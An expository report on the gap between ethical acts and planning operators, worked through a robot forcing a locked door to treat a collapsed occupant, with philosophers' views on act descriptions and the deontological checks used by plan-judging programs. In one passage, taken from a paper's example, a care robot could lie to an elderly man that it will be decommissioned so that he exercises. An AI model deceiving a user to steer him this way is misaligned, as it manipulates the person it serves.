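# What counts as an action in ethics and in automated planning, and what the difference does to machine moral judgement

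## Acts in ethics and operators in planning

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of steps that leads from a given situation to a goal. Machine ethics is a smaller field, between computer science and moral philosophy, whose researchers try to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. The two fields meet in programs that take a finished plan and classify it as permissible or impermissible under a stated principle. The principles come from ethics, where people have long used them to judge what human beings do. In planning, each step is a small formal object. Ethics and planning both call their unit an action, but they mean quite different things by it. This report therefore uses *act* for what someone does in the ordinary and ethical sense, and *operator* for the planner's formal object.

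### What an act is

An act has an agent. A door blown in by the wind may look the same as one a neighbour has broken with a shoulder, but only the neighbour has done something and can be thanked, blamed or questioned for it. Philosophers of action have long tried to say what the difference is. *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016), a planning textbook, mentions the best-known form of the puzzle, Wittgenstein's question of what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it.

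Agents act under descriptions, which means that one event can be described as several actions and the agent may intend only some of them. When a neighbour forces a door to help someone inside, the neighbour is forcing a door, entering a house and going to someone's aid, all in one event. The neighbour intends to open the door but not to wake the child next door, though waking the child is also something the neighbour does.

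Agents can also refrain from acting. A passer-by who sees through the window that someone has collapsed and walks on has refrained from helping, but a man asleep across the street has not, although neither went towards the house. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) use active and passive euthanasia to make the related point that a decision not to act has a moral side of its own.

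How much of a mind an agent needs is disputed. The survey reports the philosopher Kenneth Himma's demanding view that an agent must be capable of intentional mental states, and that a moral agent must also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. The planning textbook defines an agent more broadly, as any entity that can interact with its environment, and an action as something the agent does in order to change that environment or its own state. This is still close to everyday usage, since "in order to" implies a purpose. The formal definitions that Ghallab and colleagues give a few pages later omit the purpose and treat an action as a member of a finite set, with conditions before it and changes after it.

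### Operators, states and plans

That formal notion began with *STRIPS*, a technical note from the Stanford Research Institute in which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a problem solver for a robot that had to find its way about and move objects such as boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) published the journal version. The program keeps a world model, a set of logical statements about where things are, and searches for operators that turn this model into one from which the goal follows. An operator has a name with parameters, a precondition that must follow from the model before the operator applies, and two lists of effects, one of statements to add and one of statements to delete. Applying *goto(a,b)* deletes the statement that the robot is at *a* and adds the statement that it is at *b*.

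Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator from its associated routine. Running the routine makes the robot move, while applying the operator only changes statements in the program's memory, before anything has moved. An operator is therefore a description of what an act would change, and anyone who morally judges a plan is first judging such descriptions.

In the note, Nilsson and Fikes also list only the relations that an operator affects and assume that all others persist. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a special axiom for each thing that stayed the same, such as an object's position when the robot walks away from it, and the program might have to prove this again after every move. Researchers call this the frame problem, and the assumption avoids it. The assumption is reasonable for boxes and rooms but more problematic for a fact such as someone's consent, as the example below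 shows.

Fikes and Nilsson later wrote that planning research kept this simple formulation for many years. Later formalisms changed the notation more than the idea. Bäckström and Nebel (1995), in *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning*, replaced true-or-false statements with variables that can take several values. Their example is a cappuccino machine with four variables: the steam pressure, the coffee in the filter (fresh, used or none), the content of the cup, and whether the milk is foam. Six operators fill the filter, heat the steam, brew and so on. One plan makes a cappuccino in five steps. Another takes nine, filling the filter, emptying it, filling it again, and later emptying it twice more. Both count as plans because a plan only has to be executable and end in a state where the goal holds. Bäckström and Nebel also remark that they need not distinguish actions from operators in their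 setting.

In 1998 Drew McDermott released PDDL, a common language in which research groups could exchange planning problems and compare their planners. Fox and Long's *PDDL2.1*, which extends the language for the 2002 planning competition, describes PDDL as centred on actions and inspired by STRIPS. Fox and Long try to keep to McDermott's maxim, "physics, not advice", which he meant to exclude hints to the planner about how to search. The maxim also gives a fair idea of what an operator usually contains. In one of the paper's sample domains, the operator *drive* requires that a vehicle be at its starting place, that a road lead to the destination and that there be fuel. Its effects are a new position and a lower fuel level. The operator does not specify who owns the vehicle. A modeller could add a predicate for ownership, but planning a drive from Paris to Rome does not require one.

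*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, extends the SAS+ formalism and gives the most useful version of it for moral verdicts. A *state variable* is a feature with a finite list of possible values, such as a door that can be locked or open. A *fact* pairs a variable with one of its values, such as door=locked. A *state* is a set of facts with exactly one for each variable. An *operator* is a pair ⟨pre, eff⟩, where pre is a set of facts that must already hold and eff is a set of facts that the operator makes true, written door:=open. Applying an operator gives a new state in which the effects hold and every other variable keeps its value. An effect may have its own condition, so that pulling a lever moves it left if it was on the right and right if it was on the left.

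A planning task has four components, Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩: the variables, the operators, the initial state and the goal. The goal is a set of facts that need not cover every variable. A *plan* is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal, where each operator is applicable in the state produced by the one before it.

Moral cases often include events that nobody chooses, so Lindner and colleagues divide the set A of operators into those the agent can choose and *exogenous events*, which occur by themselves at fixed times if their preconditions hold. In their model of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one, the trolley moves on at time points 1 and 2 whatever the bystander does. After each step of the plan, the program applies any events that are due. If the plan ends before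 the last event, the program pads it with the *empty action* ε, an operator with no preconditions or effects, so that the remaining events can occur while the agent does nothing.

They also change the rules for questions of the form "what would have happened without this step?" Removing one operator from a plan often makes later ones inapplicable. Under the ordinary rules, the rest of the plan would then not be executable, and the question would have no answer. So for these questions the program skips any operator that no longer applies and continues with the next.

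Planners deliberately leave a great deal out of their models of actions. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish descriptive models, which give an action's conditions and results, from operational models, which describe how to perform it. Planning to fetch a book requires knowing which shelf it is on, whether it is within reach and whether a hand is free, while taking it down requires knowing where to put the fingers. Detailed models are hard to build, need information that nobody has at planning time, and make the search much slower. In an earlier article, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) complained that the usual models of preconditions and effects are often too abstract to help much in carrying out a plan. The textbook describes any planning model as a compromise between accuracy, computing speed and intelligibility to users, and does not include the moral importance of a detail among these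 considerations.

### A robot outside a locked house

A small case is enough to show both notions at work. A robot stands outside a locked house in which someone has collapsed. It can force the door, go in and give first aid. Five variables represent the situation, each with two values: *at* (outside, inside), *door* (locked, open), *frame* (intact, damaged), *patient* (untreated, treated) and *consent* (yes, no). The last one records whether the person in the house has agreed to the robot's coming in. There are three operators besides ε:

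- force-door = ⟨door=locked, door:=open and frame:=damaged⟩
- enter = ⟨at=outside and door=open, at:=inside⟩
- treat = ⟨at=inside, patient:=treated⟩

The goal is patient=treated. At the start, the robot is outside, the door is locked, the frame is intact, the patient is untreated and there is no consent. Only force-door applies at first, because entering requires an open door and treating requires being inside. Once the door is open, only enter applies, and once the robot is inside, only treat does. The shortest plan is therefore ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩, and any other plan just adds idle steps or a second treatment.

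| State | at | door | frame | patient | consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | outside | locked | intact | untreated | no |
| after force-door | outside | open | damaged | untreated | no |
| after enter | inside | open | damaged | untreated | no |
| after treat | inside | open | damaged | treated | no |

Under the rule about skipped steps, removing force-door also removes entering and treating, since the robot can no longer do either, and the final state is the same as the initial one, with an intact door frame and an untreated patient. If only treat is removed, the door frame is still broken and the patient is no better off.

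The last column of the table, consent, never changes. No operator has consent as a precondition or an effect, so the planner cannot take it into account. If the occupant had given the robot signed permission the day before, the planner would still return the same three steps. Marking consent=no as a bad fact would not change how any plans compare, because every state the robot can reach contains that fact.

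The STRIPS convention contributes to this. An operator that does not mention consent leaves it unchanged, which amounts to assuming that nothing the robot does affects it. In a real house, the noise might bring the patient round, and the patient might shout at the robot to get out or beg it to hurry. The modeller could make consent a precondition of enter, but no operator brings consent about, so the task would have no solution and the patient would stay on the floor. Another modeller might add an operator for calling through the letterbox. Each of these is a different *encoding*, or choice of variables and operators for the same situation, and the planner has no way to choose between them.

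The three operators retain very little of what makes something an act. The agent appears only in the division between operators that the robot can choose and events that happen anyway. The description is reduced to a label, and the planner finds the same plan if force-door is renamed *rescue-access* or *op1*. No single operator includes an intention, and the nearest equivalent is the goal, which belongs to the task as a whole. Refraining is represented by ε, which is the same whether the robot knowingly stands by or has nothing to do.

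### Moral verdicts on plans

Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and they sort the reasons given in the literature for building such machines into two groups. Some authors are worried about harm. As machines take over work from drivers, doctors or soldiers, and do more of it without supervision, people need to be able to rely on them to behave decently. Other authors are interested in ethics itself and expect that programming a theory will make it clearer. A few think that robots might one day behave better than people do.

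The survey also records a cautious alternative, which is to keep the machine from acting on its own where people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that this does not remove the moral problem, because holding the machine back is also a decision, and that it gives up whatever good the machine would have done, such as preventing accidents, which self-driving cars might do. The locked house example supports this, since a robot that stays outside until everyone agrees leaves the patient untreated. But their answer shows only that somebody has to decide, not that a program's verdict would be a good way of deciding.

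Lindner and colleagues, who have household robots and self-driving vehicles in mind, argue that such a program should judge whole plans. A planner makes a huge number of small choices, and judging each one separately can lead to serious mistakes. On its own, force-door only breaks the frame, so a utilitarian who judged step by step would have to forbid it, which would also rule out the treatment it makes possible. In a workshop version of the paper, they add that a planner that can judge whole plans could compare its own plan with one that a person or another planner suggests, and could explain its preference by naming the principles that the worse plan violates.

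The principles, in the form in which such programs apply them, come down to a sentence each:

- Deontology permits a plan if every operator in it is good or neutral in itself, whatever its effects.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no other state that the agent could reach is better than the one in which the plan ends.
- The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan that ends in some harm which would have been absent had the agent left out some of the steps.
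- The Asimovian principle, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids a plan, including the plan of doing nothing, that ends in a harm which some other plan would have avoided.
- The principle of double effect permits a plan with harmful results if none of its operators is bad in itself, the agent aims at something good and at nothing bad, the harm is not a means to the goal, and the good outweighs the bad.

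Lindner and colleagues also treat the ban on harm as a means as a principle in its own right, under the name do-no-instrumental-harm.

Moral philosophers will find some of these too simple. Deontology in ethics deals with duties, rights and promises, and much of it concerns the sort of thing the consent variable represents. In the program, it is reduced to a check on the marks a modeller has given the operators. This simplicity is useful because a computer can apply the check without further interpretation, but it also means that all the moral knowledge has to be in the encoding or the marks before the program starts.

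Planning's own standard for a good encoding does not help here. For Ghallab and colleagues, an encoding fits an environment if its states correspond to situations there and its operators to activities, so that performing an activity leads to the situation specified by its operator. Suppose the occupant of one house has told the robot to break in whenever it sees her on the floor, while the occupant of a second house has told it never to come in, whatever happens. No operator uses the variable consent, and once it is removed, the same encoding fits both houses equally well. In each, the door gives way, the frame splinters and the patient receives treatment as specified. A program that works out its verdict from this encoding, with the same marks and the same principle, must return the same verdict for both. Yet many people would say that the robot does something in the second house that it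 does not do in the first, namely override a refusal, and that this counts against breaking in even if saving the patient matters more.

If they are right that this can determine whether an act is permissible, the verdict is wrong about one of the two houses, even though the planner has made no mistake and the program has applied its principle correctly. Checking the planning and the logic will not uncover such an error. We still need to settle when a verdict on operators holds for the acts they stand for.

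## One event, many descriptions: entering and breaking in

The robot makes the same movements in both houses, but it overrides a refusal only in the second. We judge an act *under a description*, such as "forced a door", "broke in" or "saved a life", and more than one of these can be true of the same event. *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* (Imperial, 2025) credits the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe with exposing the problem that the same action can be judged good under one description and evil under another.

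### The pump and the light switch

In Anscombe's best-known example, from *Intention* (1957), a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source with a substance whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house lead a murderous government, and the poisoner has told the man about the poison and the better rulers who might take over. By moving his arm up and down, the man works the pump, refills the cistern and poisons the household. He also makes the pump click in a rhythm and contracts muscles that he could not name.

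Anscombe holds that moving the arm, working the pump, refilling the cistern and poisoning the household are four descriptions of one action. A series of "why" questions puts them in order. Asked why he is moving his arm, the man answers that he is pumping, and asked why he is pumping, he answers that he is refilling the cistern. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that each answer redescribes the same action, until the answers refer to the future and give only the intention with which he acts, here to bring about a change of government. Millgram compares such actions to Russian dolls, one inside another. If someone asks the man why he is clicking out that rhythm, he may reply that he had not noticed, which shows that he is doing it but not intentionally.

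Suppose now that nobody has told him about the poison. His arm moves as before, the household dies as before, and he still poisons them. But he does not do so intentionally, and most people would judge him very differently. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, concludes that before we hold people responsible for something, we should ask whether they knew, or should have known, that the description was true of what they were doing. It also gives the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank, although sawing Smith's plank is not a separate thing he does from sawing the plank in front of him.

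The philosopher Donald Davidson made the related point, in a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that a person's reason for an action applies to it only under some descriptions. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that he does only one thing, which can be described in these four ways. He flips the switch because he wants the light on. That is not his reason for alerting the prowler, since he doesn't know there is one, even though flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same event.

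Davidson therefore includes the description in his definition of a primary reason. *R* is a primary reason why someone did *A* under the description *d* only if *R* consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that *A*, under *d*, has that property. A desire for light and a belief that flipping the switch will produce it meet this condition under the description "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting the prowler".

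Learning someone's reason often gives us a new description of what they did. In Davidson's example, a driver who raises an arm may be signalling a turn. His other examples include telling a lie, repaying a debt and playing a knight's gambit, all of which make sense only where people share certain rules and practices. Breaking in also depends on shared rules and practices. A creature that knew nothing of homes, owners and permission could force a door, but it could not think of this as a break-in.

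### One act or several

Alvin Goldman disagreed with Anscombe and Davidson, arguing in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) that flipping the switch and turning on the light are two acts, however closely connected. The teaching notes *Act individuation and basic acts*, also from the University of Notre Dame, call Anscombe and Davidson coarse-grained theorists and Goldman a fine-grained one, and add that the distinction is a matter of degree.

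Goldman, in *Action and Crime* (1994), restates his case against the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who holds the coarse-grained view. His arguments all rely on the principle that if two acts are one, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. John moves his finger to flip a switch, which turns on a floodlight and alerts a burglar. He alerts the burglar with the floodlight, but he does not flip the switch with it. He also alerts the burglar by turning on the floodlight, but he does not move his finger by turning it on. In another case, John has been quarrelling with his wife and says "hello" very loudly when the phone rings. His bad temper explains why he said it loudly, but he would have said it anyway.

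In one moral example, Goldman owes Smith two dollars and repays him with a two-dollar bill that Goldman would have liked to keep but knows Smith will love. Repaying Smith is only his duty, but giving him that particular bill goes beyond it. If these were the same act, that act would both go beyond duty and not go beyond it.

Moore replies that some of the awkward sentences are true and only sound odd, as it would sound odd to say that the most discussed event of the decade caused a great deal of discussion. Goldman answers with a pianist, Ned, whose playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. "Ned's putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly" sounds false, but it isn't repetitive like Moore's example, so Moore needs another explanation for why it sounds odd. A coarse-grained theorist might say instead that there is one event with several aspects, each with its own causes. Goldman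 thinks that aspects divided this finely are the same things he calls separate acts. Moore also objects that on Goldman's view even the laziest person is very busy. Goldman replies that how busy someone is depends on effort and attention, not on the number of acts.

Some positions fall in between. Beardsley (1975), in *Actions and Events*, counts two acts as different when one causes the result that defines the other, but not when they are connected in the other ways Goldman lists. Alerting the burglar is a different act from flipping the switch, while saying "hello" loudly is the same act as saying "hello". Hornsby holds that there is a single action but several things the agent did, such as flipping the switch and turning on the light.

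For moral judgement, the choice mainly affects how we count wrongs. In one of Moore's cases, which Goldman takes up, Smith kills two people with a single shot. Smith has plainly done more wrong than if he had killed one, and Goldman can say there were two killings. Moore counts only one act, so he has to distinguish the wrongs by their victims. Likewise, a drunk driver who speeds along the wrong side of the road commits three offences in one piece of driving. But the law also limits how often courts may punish someone for the same act, and a person who throws one punch should not be punishable for both battery and aggravated battery. Goldman accommodates this by grouping all the acts that come from one bodily movement. Moore and Goldman can therefore each reproduce the other's count when they need to.

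Both views need descriptions. On Davidson's view, the robot does one thing, which is objectionable as a break-in and admirable as a rescue. On Goldman's, it performs two acts, a break-in and a rescue, and we still need to know how the badness of one affects the other. Goldman cites unpublished work by Holly Smith on this question. Uttering some words is not wrong in itself, but it may inherit wrongness from the lie that the speaker tells by uttering them. Frightening away a mosquito with the same breath does not inherit that wrongness. To apply this to the robot, someone must already have recognised that one of its acts is a break-in.

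### Choosing the relevant description

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) objects to two influential moral theories, including Kant's, because one action can be described in many ways. Kant's test tells us to act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that we could will everyone to follow. The robot's action at the locked house fits both "I will force my way into homes where nobody has let me in" and "I will force a door when someone behind it needs urgent help." The first looks like a policy that no one could want as a general rule, while the second looks harmless. Anscombe calls the test useless unless Kant also specifies what counts as a relevant description of an action. She adds that Kant felt so strongly about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie more specifically, for instance as a lie told in certain circumstances.

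She finds the same fault in John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to follow an established rule of utility when one covers the case, and to calculate consequences only when no rule applies or several conflict. She objects that almost any action can fall under several rules if we describe it suitably. Forcing the door, for example, falls under both a rule about respecting homes and a rule about helping the injured.

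A follower of Kant could answer that moral upbringing solves the problem. People learn early to recognise a lie, a theft or a cry for help, so they already have these categories when they apply the test. This seems a fair account of how decent people manage, but it means that the test depends on knowledge it does not supply. A program that applies such a test to a plan has had no upbringing, so it has only the categories its modeller gave it.

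Anscombe explains how richer descriptions rest on plainer facts, though she gives no rule for selecting among descriptions. A grocer has potatoes carted to her house and leaves them there. In normal circumstances, this means he supplied her with potatoes. If she ordered them and he sent a bill, she owes him money, and if she does not pay, that may make her a bilker, someone who cheats a creditor. She calls the plainer facts "brute relative to" the richer description. The plainer facts support the richer description but are not equivalent to it, because exceptional circumstances can always intervene. If the delivery was a scene in a film, for example, there may be no debt. No one could list all the exceptions in advance, since we can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the meaning of the last one.

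In *Human Acts* (1963), Eric D'Arcy asked the narrower question of which descriptions of an act a speaker may leave out. Miller (1975) sets out D'Arcy's answer in *Intentions and Consequences*, a dissertation on how to describe acts. D'Arcy adapts an example from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. A white mob in the American South is about to lynch five Black men chosen at random, and a sheriff prevents this by framing one innocent man and having him executed. D'Arcy supposes that the sheriff carries out the execution himself, and lists twelve descriptions of what he did. They begin with "He tensed his forefinger", include "He fired a gun" and "He killed a man", and end with "He committed judicial murder" and "He saved four lives".

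D'Arcy does not reject any of the twelve as false, and he accepts that we often absorb an act into its result, as when we say that A killed B without mentioning the stabbing. But he holds that some acts matter too much for this, including killing, maiming, deceiving, betraying a friend, breaking a promise, and destroying something that its owner treasures. We may not replace the terms for such acts with a term for their consequences, so "He saved four lives" is not an adequate account of what the sheriff did. D'Arcy claims that nobody can reach a sound judgement without taking these acts into account, not that they are always wrong.

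The philosopher Joseph Margolis objected that the list merely reflects our own customs. He argued that in a society where murder was the only route to the throne, people might reasonably say that a successful murderer had established his title. Miller replies that this shows only that our concepts could change, as the meaning of "bachelor" could, and I think this reply answers the objection to D'Arcy's view.

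Miller adds that the omission matters because someone who hears only that the sheriff saved four lives will assume that nothing regrettable happened along the way. The omission will not mislead a listener who already knows about the execution. A program that judges a plan is like the uninformed listener, because the encoding is all it has to go on. If the encoding records only that the robot treated the patient, it omits the broken door frame, which comes close to an item on D'Arcy's list, and the refusal, which is not on the list but surely matters to a sound judgement.

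### What makes an entry a break-in

J. L. Austin, whom Miller quotes, remarked that before we excuse someone we have to say what we are excusing, and that this is already difficult. We might say that a man took a woman's money or that he robbed her. Similarly, we might say that the robot entered the house or that it broke in.

In ordinary usage, three circumstances turn an entry into a break-in: the occupant has not consented, the agent uses force, and the place is somebody else's. With consent, forcing the door is a favour or a locksmith's job. Without force, an uninvited visitor who walks through an open door may be trespassing but has hardly broken in. People who force their own front door damage only their own property, although they may joke about breaking into their own house. Ownership is not quite the right test, however. A landlord who forces the door of a flat he has let may own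 the door, yet he breaks in on his tenant. What matters is who has the right to decide who comes in. (Burglary needs something more, typically an intent to steal or commit another crime inside.)

An emergency and a mistaken address both count in the robot's favour, but in different ways. As the table shows, the planning task from the locked house example contains little of this.

| Circumstance | Effect on the moral description | Place in the robot's planning task |
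|---|---|---|
| No consent | Makes a forced entry a break-in | A variable that no operator uses |
| Force | Distinguishes breaking in from walking in | The damaged frame, an effect of force-door |
| Someone else's home | Gives another person the right to refuse entry | None |
| Emergency | May justify the entry | The untreated patient and the goal |
| Mistaken address | May excuse the agent | None, because the task does not separate beliefs from facts |

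In an emergency, the robot knows what it is doing and has a good reason for it. D'Arcy, following Jeremy Bentham, holds that special circumstances may change our evaluation of an act but not its description. On this view the robot did break in, and was right to. Anscombe holds that circumstances can also change whether some acts count as unjust. She thinks it is always unjust to punish someone for a crime he clearly did not commit, but that taking someone's property without legal procedure is unjust only in normal circumstances. If we can divert a flood by blowing up a man's machine, his claim to the machine may lapse, in which case destroying it does him no injustice. She warns that a better outcome does not always override such a claim, and that for most cases the only standard is what is reasonable, which we can teach only through examples.

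The two views are more compatible than they first appear. "The robot forced her door without her consent" remains true in an emergency, as D'Arcy would insist, but "the robot wronged her" may no longer follow, as Anscombe's example suggests. The emergency cannot block that inference in the same way if the occupant told the robot never to come in, whatever happened, because she had emergencies in mind when she refused. Whether her refusal should prevail remains a hard question even after she has collapsed.

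A mistaken address affects moral judgement through what the agent knows. Suppose the robot has orders to go to number 14 and forces the door of number 41, where nobody is ill. It has forced a stranger's door, just as the man with the saw has cut Smith's plank, but it did not know it was doing so. The mistake excuses the robot, or the people responsible for it, only if they could not reasonably have known better. Even then, somebody may still have to pay to repair the stranger's door.

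### Operator labels and the opening hand

Renaming force-door did not change the robot's plan, and the same is true of any operator, even though an operator's label looks like a description of an act. Let γ(s, o) be the state that results from applying operator *o* in state *s*. If *o₁* and *o₂* have the same preconditions and effects, then they apply in the same states, and γ(s, o₁) = γ(s, o₂) in each of those states. We can therefore replace one with the other anywhere in a plan and still have a plan. If a modeller adds an operator *intrude* with the same preconditions and effects as *enter*, then ⟨force-door, intrude, treat⟩ solves the task as well as ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩ does. The names do not affect which sequences count as plans, although a program might choose between these two alphabetically.

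Changing the description of an act can make a true explanation false, even though the event is the same, as when Davidson replaces "flipped the switch" with "alerted the prowler". The choice between the labels *enter* and *intrude* matters only to people who read the plan or use the label to decide which moral mark to give the operator, so a verdict can change with the encoding.

No single operator in the task corresponds to breaking in. By itself, *force-door* only damages the door, and a robot that stopped there would have vandalised the house without entering it. *Enter* takes the robot through a door that is already open. A person would say that the robot broke in by forcing the door and going inside, but the planner has only the two steps in sequence and no name for the combination.

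Planning researchers met a physical version of this problem in the 1990s. Christopher Geib described it in an abstract in *CLiFF Notes* (Stone and Levison 1995), the annual report of a language and computation laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. An agent opens its hand in the same way whether it is stacking an object or dropping it. If something supports the object from below, the agent has stacked it. Otherwise the object falls and may break, and the agent has dropped it.

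The planners that Geib discusses could not use the same operator to release an object when stacking and to drop an object in order to break it. The modeller had to write a separate operator for each, which gave the planner more operators to search through and stored the same knowledge twice. Geib also objected that separate operators failed to capture what the two cases have in common, the opening of the hand. He blamed the failure to distinguish actions, which he defined as sets of movements, from effects, the changes that those movements cause in particular circumstances. He designed his own planner, ItPlanS, to let an agent use an action for any of its effects, and tried it in three domains, including short-order cooking.

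Conditional effects, which Lindner and colleagues include in their formalism, offer another solution. A single operator *open-hand* can place the object on its support if there is one and on the floor otherwise. The planner still does not represent stacking or dropping, but it can distinguish the two cases by where the object ends up.

Consent is harder to handle in this way, because it need not leave any physical trace. Whether the occupant invited the robot or forbade it to come in, the robot ends up in the same hall beside the same splintered frame. The final states differ in the value of consent, but so did the initial states, and no effect of *enter* depends on it. A modeller could make the results of entering differ by adding a variable, perhaps *intruded*, and giving *enter* an extra effect: if consent=no, then intruded:=yes. But the modeller would then have decided in advance that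 entering without consent is always an intrusion, even when the occupant is unconscious and nobody has ever asked her.

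## How a program decides that an action is bad in itself

A planner treats operators with the same preconditions and effects as interchangeable, whatever their names, so a program that judges plans needs a separate source of moral information. Lindner and colleagues add this information to the planning task as a *moral valuation*, u, which assigns a number to every fact and to every operator that the agent can choose, but not to exogenous events. The number is negative if the fact or operator is morally bad, positive if it is good, and zero if it is indifferent.

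The deontological test uses only the numbers on the operators. A plan ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩ passes if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every operator aᵢ in it, so a single bad operator makes the whole plan impermissible. Other principles use the numbers on the facts, whose sum over the final state is the value of the plan's outcome. These numbers can be of any size because a utilitarian has to weigh five deaths against one. Harm that the agent causes and later repairs does not affect the sum, unless the modeller adds a fact that records the harm and stays true until the end.

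### Separate numbers for operators and facts

Lindner and colleagues do not require the two sets of numbers to agree. An operator can have the value 0 even if all its effects are bad, or a negative value even if all its effects are good. They allow this because deontology takes actions to be good or bad *per se*, regardless of what they bring about. They leave the modeller to make the numbers consistent where that seems desirable, and point out that sometimes it isn't.

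Giving each operator a number that doesn't depend on its effects is sensible for a deontological principle. If the program calculated the number from the effects, force-door would be bad because it damages the frame, and the test would amount to judging consequences one step at a time. Separate numbers also let the program condemn a lie that does some good. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) takes an example of this from the film *Robot & Frank*. A robot looks after an elderly man who has grown fond of it, and it wants him to exercise. It can beg him to, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. Either method may work, so the outcome does not distinguish them. The modellers therefore stipulate that begging is neutral and lying is bad, and the lie fails the test.

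Their system can also explain the verdict, but its explanation, "lying to Frank is bad", only puts the modellers' number into words. The program can't give a further reason, because nothing in the model explains why lying is bad. Suppose Frank's family really had decided to get rid of the robot if his health declined. The robot could then say the same words to him, with the same effect, and they would be true, but somebody would have to notice this and change the number.

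The test is also fast, because the program goes through the plan once and checks one number per step, so its running time grows linearly with the plan's length. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that the 2020 journal version of the work by Lindner and colleagues covers deontology about both acts and goals, and that each takes linear time to check. Checking the utilitarian principle is as hard as planning itself, since the program may have to search for a better state that the agent could have reached.

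Stenseke and Balkenius write that deontology assumes we already know which rules are right and how to apply them in every situation. One of their experiments shows how much time a ready-made rule can save. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose consequences were worth between −40 and +40. One algorithm tried all the actions and then compared their results again at every decision. Another did the same until it had found the best action for a situation, then stored that action as a rule. The second algorithm did equally well in a twentieth of the time. Its rules came from earlier calculations, whereas in the deontological test for plans the modeller supplies the rules.

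### One operator instead of two

For the locked house, let u(treated) = 5, u(untreated) = −5 and u(damaged) = −1, and let every other fact and every operator have the value 0. The initial state is worth −5, because the patient is untreated. Forcing the door lowers this to −6, entering does not change it, and treating the patient raises it to 5 − 1 = 4. The deontological test does not use these sums. The plan ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩ passes because all three of its operators have the value 0.

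Another modeller might think of getting into the house as one thing that the robot does, and write a single operator in place of force-door and enter:

- break-in = ⟨at=outside and door=locked, at:=inside, door:=open and frame:=damaged⟩

This modeller believes that breaking into people's homes is wrong in itself and sets u(break-in) = −1, leaving all the other numbers the same. The shortest plan is now ⟨break-in, treat⟩. It ends in the same state as before, which is still worth 4, but it fails the test because it contains an operator with a negative number. A robot that carried out either plan would make the same movements, do the same damage and help the same patient.

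Both modellers have given their operators reasonable values. Locksmiths force doors for a living, and there is nothing wrong with walking through an open door, so 0 is reasonable for both steps. But deontologists tend to call breaking into a home wrong in itself.

The same disagreement could arise over published models of the trolley problem. In the version by Lindner and colleagues, the operator *pull* only moves the lever, and exogenous events then carry the trolley into the man on the side track. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler version in which *pull* itself has the effect that one person will die and five will not. Both versions have u(pull) = 0, so their deontological verdicts agree. A modeller who looked only at the effects in the simpler version could also have named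 the operator *kill-one-to-save-five*, and might then have hesitated to call it neutral.

In the related footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man onto the track. Lindner and colleagues assume that pushing is inherently bad and set u(push) = −1. Most people would agree, but their test does not support the assumption.

### A jammed door

The modeller of the three-step plan could try to make the two verdicts agree by giving force-door the value −1 as well. Then ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩ fails, just as ⟨break-in, treat⟩ does. But the robot's plan would also fail when a woman whose front door has jammed asks it to force the door. Consent has the value yes, and only her own door frame is at risk, but the valuation gives force-door the same value in every state, so her consent cannot change it.

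Moving the −1 from force-door to enter would be worse, because the robot could then not follow its owner through an open door.

A more promising remedy is to split the operator. One version of force-door could have consent=yes as a precondition and the value 0, and the other could have consent=no and the value −1. This deals with the jammed door, but other circumstances matter too. If the modeller also wants to distinguish emergencies from ordinary days, and the right address from the wrong one, force-door needs eight versions. Ten such circumstances would require 1,024. The modeller would also have to think of all the circumstances in advance, and Anscombe used the example of the grocer's potatoes to argue that nobody can list every exception.

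### Deleting the bad operators

A planner can also use the numbers to avoid producing impermissible plans in the first place. Krarup and colleagues do this by removing every operator with a negative number from the planning task, which leaves A′ = {a ∈ A : u(a) ≥ 0}. They keep the variables, the initial state and the goal. Any plan found for the new task is also a plan for the old one and passes the deontological test. If the planner finds none, no permissible plan exists.

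The three-step encoding with the original numbers has nothing to remove, and the robot goes in. In the encoding with break-in, only treat and the empty action remain. The robot cannot treat anyone from outside, so the planner reports that the task has no solution. It reports the same if force-door is the bad operator, since nothing else opens the door.

Suppose the domain contains force-door, enter and break-in, and only break-in has a negative number. The planner deletes break-in and returns ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩. The robot still breaks in, but its plan uses one more operator. The table lists all four cases.

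| Operators for getting in | Bad operator | Verdict on getting in and treating the patient | Plan after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| force-door, enter | none | Permissible | force-door, enter, treat |
| break-in | break-in | Impermissible | None |
| force-door, enter | force-door | Impermissible | None |
| force-door, enter, break-in | break-in | Depends on which operators the plan uses | force-door, enter, treat |

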